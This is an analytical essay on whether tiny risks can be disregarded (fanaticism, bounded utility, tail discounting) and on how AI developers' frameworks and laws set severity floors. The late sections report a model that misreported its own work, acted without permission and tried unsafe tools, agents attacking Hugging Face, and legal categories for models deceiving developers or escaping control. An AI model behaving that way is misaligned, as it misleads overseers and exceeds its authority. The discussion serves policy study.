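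In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) reply that their original argument had already allowed for different cut-offs at different levels of uncertainty, and that they had argued the dilemma returns at each level. Requiring strong evidence prevents people from mistaking ignorance for safety, but small risks still accumulate. In the example of the million devices, even if engineers knew every owner's risk precisely, the risks would add up to one expected death.

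### Abnormal instead of improbable

The philosopher Martin Smith proposes judging risks by how abnormal they are, meaning how much special explanation they would need if they happened. If a 20-minute bus ride takes an hour, something must have gone wrong, such as a breakdown or a road closure. An opponent having a better hand at poker may be unlikely, but it needs no special explanation. On Smith's theory, people may leave a sufficiently abnormal outcome out of a decision. They weigh the remaining outcomes using ordinary probabilities.

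Disregarding risks for being abnormal, rather than improbable, solves one version of the problem of dividing up risks. Suppose that a house has a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing asbestos, which is equally likely to be blue or brown, and that the cut-off is 1 in 15,000. Each kind has a probability of 1 in 20,000, so the owner could disregard each kind separately but not asbestos in general. With abnormality, finding asbestos of any kind is exactly as abnormal as finding the less abnormal kind, so if asbestos is normal enough to count, at least one kind is too.

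Smith's theory also treats random draws more strictly. Every number in a fair lottery needs as little explanation as any other, so if drawing a particular number would kill someone, nobody may disregard that risk, however many numbers there are. This matters for language models, which choose their words by a random draw. If a developer knows that a model gives a lethal answer with probability one in a billion, such an answer would need no special explanation if it occurred, so the developer could not disregard the risk.

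But abnormality can fail badly when many risks accumulate. Suppose that a million devices have each passed thorough tests, so that any failure would need a special explanation. A failure somewhere among them is then no less abnormal than the least abnormal single failure. An owner of all the devices might be allowed to disregard it, even if its probability is 63%. (Smith has acknowledged a version of this problem, about a roof that falls if any one of twenty props gives way.)

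Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, raise three other objections. Smith's theory permits dominated choices, such as choosing the more dangerous paint. It also seems to allow doctors to disregard diseases that are abnormal but cheap to treat, such as Addison's disease. Finally, it could exclude the worst outcomes, because these are sometimes the most abnormal. Radon gas, for example, is more dangerous at extreme concentrations, which are also more unusual.

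Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers that abnormality depends on the evidence. A patient's symptoms can make a rare disease the most normal explanation. Someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite may reasonably ignore the chance of early Lyme disease when booking a holiday. Statistics showing that building materials usually release little radon do not make a high level abnormal in Smith's sense, but a clean test of the particular materials would.

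Smith suggests dealing with dominated choices by using full expected value to break ties, which would exclude the more dangerous paint. This works only for exact ties. If the safer paint cost one cent more, an analyst who left out the cancer risk would rank the more dangerous one higher.

Smith accepts that his theory sometimes allows people to disregard extreme outcomes, and he thinks it should. He describes someone choosing between two grocery shops. The road to one passes diplomatic buildings, so driving there adds a tiny chance of hitting an envoy's car, disrupting negotiations and starting a nuclear war. Multiplied by billions of deaths, this chance could outweigh differences in price and distance, yet it seems absurd to choose a shop on that basis.

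### Fanaticism

Philosophers call a way of making decisions fanatical if, for every modest certain outcome and every probability above zero, some outcome is large enough to outweigh the certain one at that probability. Maximising expected value is fanatical if there is no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. Under this rule, a loss of V with probability p is worse than a certain loss of v whenever V is greater than v/p. If p is one in a billion, V has to be more than a billion times v.

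Hayden Wilkinson defended fanaticism in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). One of his main arguments concerns parts of the world that nobody can now affect:

1. The total value of the world includes this background, such as how happy people were in ancient civilisations.
2. Nobody knows how good or bad the background is. If this uncertainty is wide enough, a gamble can have a better chance than a modest certainty of exceeding every possible total.
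3. An option that has this property is better. Even most opponents of fanaticism accept this.
4. Opponents of fanaticism must therefore take the gamble while they are uncertain about the background. Yet they would refuse it if they knew the background, whatever they learned.

In an example of the second step, value is measured in lives, and the background follows a two-sided exponential distribution with a scale of 1,000. One option saves one life for certain, and the other has a 1% chance of saving 106. After adding the background, the gamble is more likely than the certain option to exceed any given total. For this to hold at smaller probabilities, the background uncertainty has to be wider. Someone who rejects such gambles would have a reason to study ancient history before giving to charity, even though nothing they learned could change what the charity does.

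One can resist this by denying that the value of the background should affect the decision. A developer who counts only the harm its own product causes can ignore ancient history. But Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, give an argument that does not involve a background. It also applies to bad outcomes, which matter more here.

A 99% chance of ten deaths seems worse than one certain death, and a 98% chance of a hundred deaths seems worse still. Each step multiplies the number of deaths by ten and the probability by 0.99, so after 2,062 steps the probability is about one in a billion. If every step makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive, then a one-in-a-billion chance of 10^2062 deaths is worse than one certain death.

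One way to avoid this conclusion is to hold that, at some point in the series, a slightly higher probability of a smaller disaster is worse than a slightly lower probability of a disaster of any size. Beckstead and Thomas call this view timidity, and they call accepting the conclusion recklessness. The only other way to avoid the conclusion is to deny that "worse than" is transitive. They argue that all three options are hard to accept.

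The number of people who could die limits the practical force of the argument. The tenth step already involves more deaths than there are people alive. To reach a probability of one in a billion without exceeding 8 billion deaths, each step could increase the death toll by only about 1.1% while reducing the probability by 1%, and it is far from obvious that such a step makes things worse. If only people now alive count, no risk below about one in 8 billion can outweigh a certain death, even by expected value. Fanaticism is a much greater concern for someone who also counts future generations. If 10^16 future lives are at stake, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means an expected loss of ten million lives.

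Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that expected value may also be unable to rank the options people actually have, because the probabilities of very large values in the distant future may fall too slowly as those values increase. He proposes a stronger extension of the theory that can rank them.

### Bounds, rounding and tails

A bounded utility function puts a limit on how good or bad any outcome can be. If nothing can be more than a million times as bad as one death, a risk below one in a million can never outweigh a certain death. For example, let the badness of N deaths be:

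M × N/(N + M), where M = 1 million

Suppose the badness of an outcome approaches a limit of 1 million as the number of deaths grows. One death counts as almost exactly 1, a million deaths count as 500,000, 4 billion count as 999,750, and 8 billion count as 999,875. The second 4 billion deaths therefore add only as much badness as 125 separate deaths. A higher limit would reduce this effect, but it would also let smaller probabilities dominate decisions.

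*How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019) proposes rounding very small probabilities down to zero, whatever is at stake, while keeping the full value of each outcome. This prevents fanaticism but creates several new problems. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) points out that people who exclude unlikely possibilities become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one with the same probability. The result also depends on how finely they divide the possible outcomes. With a cut-off of one in a million, 10,000 different catastrophes, each with a probability of one in a billion, would all round to zero, although the chance that one of them happens is one in 100,000.

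Everyday precautions also show how small risks add up. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a ten-mile drive carries a risk of death of about one in nine million. Someone who rounded this to zero on every trip would never wear a seatbelt, although half a million miles of driving carry a risk of about 1 in 180. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests that wearing a seatbelt makes sense because it reduces this overall risk, so the practice provides no reason to make sacrifices for isolated one-in-a-million chances.

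Petra Kosonen has examined tail discounting, which avoids the problem of description. A decision-maker ranks all outcomes from worst to best and ignores a fixed amount of probability at each end. With the 10,000 catastrophes, they would ignore the worst millionth and count the other nine millionths. How finely they divide the outcomes makes no difference, because the amount of probability they ignore stays the same.

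However, ignoring a fixed slice of the worst outcomes can make whether one risk counts depend on an unrelated one. Suppose an assessment ignores the worst one-in-a-million slice, and the worst outcome is a fault with a one-in-a-million chance of killing 1,000 people. The fault fills the slice, so fixing it is worth nothing in the assessment. If a separate danger with the same probability could kill a million people, that danger would fill the slice instead, and fixing the fault would become worthwhile even though the fault itself had not changed.

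### Two test cases

Suppose a developer's new model has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all 8 billion people. In a separate case, 1,000 developers each release a model that adds a one-in-10-million chance of the same catastrophe, so together they create a risk of about one in 10,000. With a cut-off of one in a million and the limit on badness from the example above, a developer who looks only at the risk its own model adds would count it as follows:

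| Rule | One-in-a-billion catastrophe | One developer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths, no cut-off | 8 deaths | 800 deaths |
| Bounded badness | 0.001 deaths | 0.1 deaths |
| Rounding to zero | Nothing | Nothing |
| Tail discounting | Nothing | Nothing |
| Smith's theory | Depends on the cause | Depends on the cause |

A developer can count a risk and still release the model. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, roughly what American agencies assume, removing the one-in-a-billion risk is worth $80 million. That is a lot to spend on one safeguard, but it is finite, so the developer can compare it with the model's benefits. Counting future generations would raise the figure enormously. Removing one developer's share of the joint risk would be worth $8 billion.

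With rounding or tail discounting, each of the 1,000 developers would spend nothing, even though their joint risk is a hundred times the cut-off. They can avoid this by applying the cut-off to the total probability of the catastrophe, whoever causes it, instead of the probability that each developer adds. Adler calls these the simple and incremental probabilities. The simple probability is about one in 10,000, which is too high to round to zero. Withholding one developer's model would lower it by one in 10 million, so that developer's share counts almost in full, as about 800 deaths. The same holds for tail discounting, because the probability of the catastrophe is greater than the total probability that this method ignores.

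But applying the cut-off to the total risk brings back the risks it was supposed to exclude. If other causes, such as nuclear war or a natural pandemic, already make a catastrophe of this size more likely than one in a million, the one-in-a-billion risk also counts in full. The cut-off may then exclude almost nothing, whereas it excludes nearly everything if a developer applies it only to its own contribution. Lundgren and Stefánsson describe the same dilemma for chemicals.

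Placing a limit on how bad an outcome can count as makes the assessment depend less on whether developers are considered separately or together. The expected harm is equivalent to 0.1 deaths for each developer and about 100 for all of them. But these figures treat the death of everyone as only a million times as bad as one death, and few people would accept that as the reason for setting the risk aside.

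Under Smith's theory, whether the developer may disregard the catastrophe depends on how it could come about. If several well-tested safeguards would have to fail, the catastrophe is abnormal and the developer may disregard it. The developer may then also disregard the joint risk, even though its probability is one in 10,000. If the catastrophe could result from an unlucky random draw, nobody may disregard it, however improbable it is.

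Expected deaths are the most consistent measure across the two cases because the developers' shares add up to the total. This holds only if each developer actually increases the risk, which needs checking for the same reason as with Kagan's chickens. The measure also requires estimating a one-in-a-billion probability, and the evidence for such an estimate can be good or almost nonexistent.

### Low probability and ignorance

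Lundgren and Stefánsson illustrate the difference with two coins. You have excellent evidence that one is fair. The other has either two heads or two tails, and you don't know which. Heads has a probability of 50% for both, but you are much surer of that figure for the fair coin.

The same contrast can arise with failures. Suppose engineers know that a system fails once in a billion uses. Another system may contain a defect that makes it fail once in a million uses. The engineers think there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the defect exists, and without it the system cannot fail. For a single use, both have a failure probability of one in a billion. Over a billion uses, they behave very differently:

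| | Known failure rate | Possible defect |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 0.1% |
| Average failures if there are any | 1.6 | 1,000 |

If each failure does the same harm, the expected loss is the same. But the defect would produce about a thousand failures at once. That may be worse than a thousand failures spread over many products and years, because hospitals, insurers or courts may be unable to cope.

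Engineers can also learn more by testing for the possible defect. If it exists, a test of three million uses has a 95% chance of revealing it. If the test finds no failures, the probability of the defect falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000. The same test of the system with the known rate would almost certainly find nothing, and the engineers would learn nothing new. An assessor who disregards both risks because they have the same probability would therefore miss an easy opportunity to learn whether one of them is dangerous.

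Some philosophers think such differences affect which risks people may disregard. *Expected Value Fanaticism*, an overview of the debate, lists discounting based on knowledge as an alternative to discounting based on probability alone. Lundgren and Stefánsson mention the view that cautious decision-makers should use a lower cut-off, or none, when they have little confidence in an estimate. On that view, the possible defect would be harder to disregard than the known failure rate.

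A very low probability estimate needs especially good evidence, because the chance that the calculation is wrong may be far larger than the estimate. An inspector can confirm that a lottery's odds are one in a billion by checking that the machine is fair and counting the numbers. For a catastrophe that has never happened, "one in a billion" may mean only that nobody has thought of a way it could happen. That can justify spending little on the risk for now, but it doesn't show that the probability is below any cut-off.

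## Cut-offs in AI safety frameworks and law

Regulators in some industries set a maximum probability for disasters. American aviation rules limit the probability of each failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" to one in a billion per flight hour. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) converts this into one such event in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. AI developers and lawmakers also set thresholds, but they mostly base them on the severity of a harm or the abilities of a model, and rarely state a probability.

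### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

European guidance on the equivalent aviation rule explains where the number comes from. Past records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's own systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed all system failures together a probability of one in ten million. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

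(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) × (1/100) = 1/1,000,000,000

The limit of one in a billion per hour is therefore each failure's share of a total. It would be far too lenient for an aircraft with 10,000 ways to crash, because the aircraft could meet the limit for each one and still crash once every 100,000 hours on average.

British nuclear regulators use bands instead of a single limit. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the boundaries for the risk that a plant will kill a member of the public:

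| Risk of death per plant-year | Band | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable | Reduce the risk, whatever the cost |
| In between | Tolerable | Reduce the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit |
| Below 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable | Usually nothing more |

Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets the upper limit for workers at 1 in 1,000 a year. Only the lowest boundary is a cut-off below which risks can be set aside. In the middle band, which spans a factor of 100, operators still have to weigh every risk against the cost of reducing it.

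These limits are workable because hours of flight are comparable across airlines, and years of operation are comparable across nuclear plants. Engineers can test a valve on its own, calculate what happens if several fail together, and check their estimates against decades of accident reports. Aviation does not apply its numerical limit to flight software, which cannot be tested for long enough to show that it meets the limit. Certifiers instead judge software mainly by how carefully its developers wrote and checked it.

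A language model has no agreed unit of use and no separate parts with known failure rates. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) nevertheless proposes that public bodies set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, and notes that no major jurisdiction has done so. It adds that people now use AI for tasks that used to depend on human instinct, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first. Nobody has accident records for these tasks from which to derive an acceptable rate, so regulators would have to build a consensus from scratch.

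Many regulators accept a risk of one in a million a year for an individual, but they disagree widely about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable probabilities from one in a million a year, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion a year, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. An AI regulator that wanted to copy a cut-off from another industry would have to choose among values that differ by a factor of up to 100,000.

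### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues gave the first full account of how AI developers could use two kinds of cut-off, called risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a developer might promise that releasing a model will not raise the yearly chance of a $10 billion cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points. A capability threshold requires additional safeguards once a model can do a specified task, such as planning that attack.

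A capability is only one of the causes of harm. Suppose a model raises a criminal group's yearly chance of carrying out a major attack from 0.1% to 0.2%. The same capability adds 0.01 expected attacks a year if ten groups are trying, and one a year if 1,000 groups are trying.

The proposed remedy is to derive the capability threshold from a risk threshold:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Trace the paths that lead from a model's capabilities to harm.
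3. Find the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards, and make that the capability threshold.

A developer that sets a risk threshold can measure cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and so divide its safety budget consistently. Committing to the threshold in advance also makes it harder for the developer to decide later that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But a company that cannot move the threshold may be tempted to lower its risk estimate instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps in the chain of events leading to harm, so that no single assessor controls the result. Because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable, they recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds for now and using risk thresholds to help set them.

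Later proposals suggest ways to work around the unreliable estimates. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* would let developers describe severity with a scenario, as long as they give it a numerical probability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the US Food and Drug Administration, which considers how likely a medical device is to malfunction, how likely a malfunction is to hurt the patient, and how many patients will use the device. The number of patients accounts for deployment scale, which a capability threshold leaves out.

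*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* argues that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero. No estimate could show that a probability is zero. The requirement makes more sense as a design rule, like the aviation rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. An engineer can check a design against that rule by looking for single points of failure, without estimating probabilities.

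According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers still mostly use capability thresholds to decide which risks are acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company 4% on setting a risk tolerance, partly because its framework ruled out "severe harm" without defining it.

### Which harms the developers leave out

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover only very severe harms, and none sets a numerical limit on the probability of those harms.

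| | Severity floor | Is there a figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Catastrophic risk | No, though one weapons threshold refers to COVID-19 |
| OpenAI | Severe harm | Yes, in people and dollars |
| Google DeepMind | Harm at "severe scale" | No |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the clearest cut-off. It defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set the threshold this high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms. The framework also restricts its main categories to harms that are instantaneous or irremediable, which leaves out damage that builds up slowly and that people could still repair.

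When OpenAI adopted this version in April 2025, it removed persuasion from the framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations after release. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but argued that this did not excuse OpenAI from tracking the capability.

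Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. One company's framework therefore covers this kind of harm while another's does not, although nobody had discovered a difference in its severity between the two companies. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) also added "tracked capability levels" below its critical ones. According to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger a proportionate assessment once a risk is significant but not yet critical. They resemble the British middle band but are based on capabilities instead of probabilities.

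Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes catastrophic risks in general terms, as risks of the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". One of its thresholds concerns novel chemical or biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on social effects.

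Until February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that this included a promise to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic reasons that the total risk depends on every developer, and that the world might become less safe if careful companies stopped while careless ones continued.

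OpenAI uses a capability threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches the "Critical" level if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company changed several safety practices in response to this finding and to the attack on Hugging Face, and began rewriting the framework. OpenAI did not wait for proof that the model had reached the threshold, which is sensible when test results are uncertain.

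### What "low" and "very low" mean

Anthropic (2026) says that its new risk reports "quantify risk" across all its released models, but its best-known risk rating of the year was in words. In a February report, the company rated the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage leading to a catastrophe as very low but not negligible. This wording implies that some smaller risk would be negligible, but doesn't specify how small.

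Other fields attach very different numbers to such words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for any probability up to 10%. Britain's nuclear regulators call a risk "broadly acceptable" if it is below one in a million a year. Someone who read "very low" in the wrong one of these senses could be off by a factor of 100,000.

In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says that a developer should make a strong argument that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. Suppose that a model raises the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 100 million people from 0.1% to 0.11%. An increase of a tenth may not sound significant, but this one adds 10,000 expected deaths a year. Koessler and colleagues advise stating increases in absolute terms, noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5%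 rise in deaths from shark attacks.

OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" labels describe what a model can do, so a model with a High capability may still pose a low risk if its safeguards work. The framework requires those safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI does not specify how much assurance it needs, which makes the commitment weak.

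Developers have a reason to prefer words to numbers, since a figure such as 0.01% would suggest more precision than their evidence can support. Anthropic said in the system cards for two of its models that ruling out one of its research thresholds required more subjective judgement than it would like. But a wide range can express that uncertainty. Even one as vague as "between one in 100 and one in 100,000 a year" gives a regulator more information than "very low", and later evidence could show the range to be wrong.

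### Definitions in California, New York and the European Union

According to GovAI, the developers' frameworks were a foundation for the laws in all three places, which would help explain why the laws also have severity floors.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

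Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, and the threshold for these is lower. If a developer loses control of a model, an injury to one person is enough. One category requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 set its threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also covered some events that hurt nobody, such as a model acting without a user's request, if they were evidence that such harm had become more likely. Later amendments brought the definitions much closer to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

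The European Union's AI Act sets a much lower threshold for incidents. An incident counts as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to even one death, serious harm to even one person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

Under the European Union's code of practice, developers of the most capable general-purpose models should define tiers of risk, mainly by capability, and justify which tiers they consider acceptable. They must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code gives no number for an acceptable risk, so each developer proposes its own cut-off, although European regulators can challenge the reasoning.

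Under the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which do not yet apply, a developer will have to judge that the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk are both acceptable. A system with fifty individually tolerable hazards could therefore still be unacceptable. However, the requirement covers one system at a time, so it would not address the combined risk from the same small hazard repeated across many products.

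### A harm below every line

Suppose a popular chatbot gives slightly wrong advice about when to take a common painkiller. Over a year, 50 million people follow it and each has a stomach ache for four hours, which adds up to about 22,800 years of stomach ache. If each person also loses $30 in wages, the lost wages total $1.5 billion.

This cost is above California's figure, but it would not count under the state's law. Lost wages are not damage to property, the cases do not form a single incident, and bad advice about painkillers is not a weapon, a crime or an escape from control. Nobody has died or suffered a serious injury, so there is no serious incident under European law either. OpenAI's floor is hundreds of billions of dollars, and this sum is less than 1% of the smallest amount that could fit that description. The harm would not meet Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe, which requires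 a threat to civilisation, and it would be hard to describe as harm at a severe scale in Google DeepMind's sense.

The European definition of systemic risk comes closest to covering this case, because it mentions a model's reach and its effects on public health. But it applies only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a much weaker model could give the same advice. Consumer law or the company's ordinary quality checks might still deal with the problem, but those checks depend on somebody noticing a pattern, and a person with a stomach ache has little reason to connect it to a chatbot's advice.

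### The case for and against severity floors

A severity cut-off lets a limited number of experts focus on the failures that could do the most damage. It also makes a law easier to enforce, because a court can count deaths and dollars of damage more easily than it can settle whether a flattering answer harmed anyone. If one ChatGPT response in a million failed slightly and the law required a report of each failure, OpenAI would have had to file 2,500 reports a day in mid-2025. Officials might well have missed a serious incident among them.

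These are good reasons not to report every slight failure separately, but much weaker reasons not to count slight failures at all. A developer could publish one report with an estimated yearly total for each common kind of slight failure, instead of 900,000 separate reports. OpenAI's deployment simulation already produces the rates needed for this, at least for failures common enough to appear in the simulation.

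Floors can also hide a risk that many developers share. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes how companies increasingly judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a baseline. Some use their own previous model as the baseline, and others use a competitor's. If each release raises the risk by 5%, every increase may look acceptable, but after 20 releases the risk will be about 2.7 times as high. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also include their rivals' future models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

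Regulators can prevent the baseline from getting worse. European transport regulators require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing ones, so the baseline can only stay the same or improve. An AI regulator could adopt the same rule, or fix the baseline at a particular date.

Finally, a cut-off based on harm that has already happened can exclude the most informative warnings. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not injure anyone. Under California's definitions, the attack would probably be a critical safety incident only if it met the conditions for deception, which exclude some behaviour during tests. Precursor analysis would count the attack whether or not it met those conditions.

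### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers also hold models back for failures that no severity floor covers. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for complex tasks with little human help, in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gives two reasons. The model was less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and had not done. It was also worse at keeping to what it was authorised to do. It went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might have been unsafe.

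The new model was better at finishing demanding tasks, at writing and at avoiding what OpenAI calls laziness. Jain described a trade-off between these qualities and staying within bounds, since a model that gives up at every obstacle will rarely exceed its authority but is not much use. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI seems to have treated staying within scope as a minimum requirement. If it had simply added up the model's strengths and weaknesses, enough progress on laziness could have made up for the decline in scope.

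The reports do not give the rate at which either model exceeded its authority, or the rate OpenAI would have accepted. The threshold may have been a fixed number or the predecessor's score. The predecessor's score would have been a demanding threshold, because OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. It would also have resembled the European transport rule, with a baseline that improves from one model to the next.

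A high bar makes sense here because the severity varies so much when agents go beyond their task. One agent might edit an extra file and waste a few minutes, while others have attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI may also have lost little by holding the model back. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had added two other models to the GPT-6 series the week before and expected to release more soon. The decision therefore gives only limited evidence of what the company would do if the same failure appeared in a model it could not easily replace. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that month, with additional safeguards, after failing to rule out that the model had reached the highest level of cyber capability in the company's framework.
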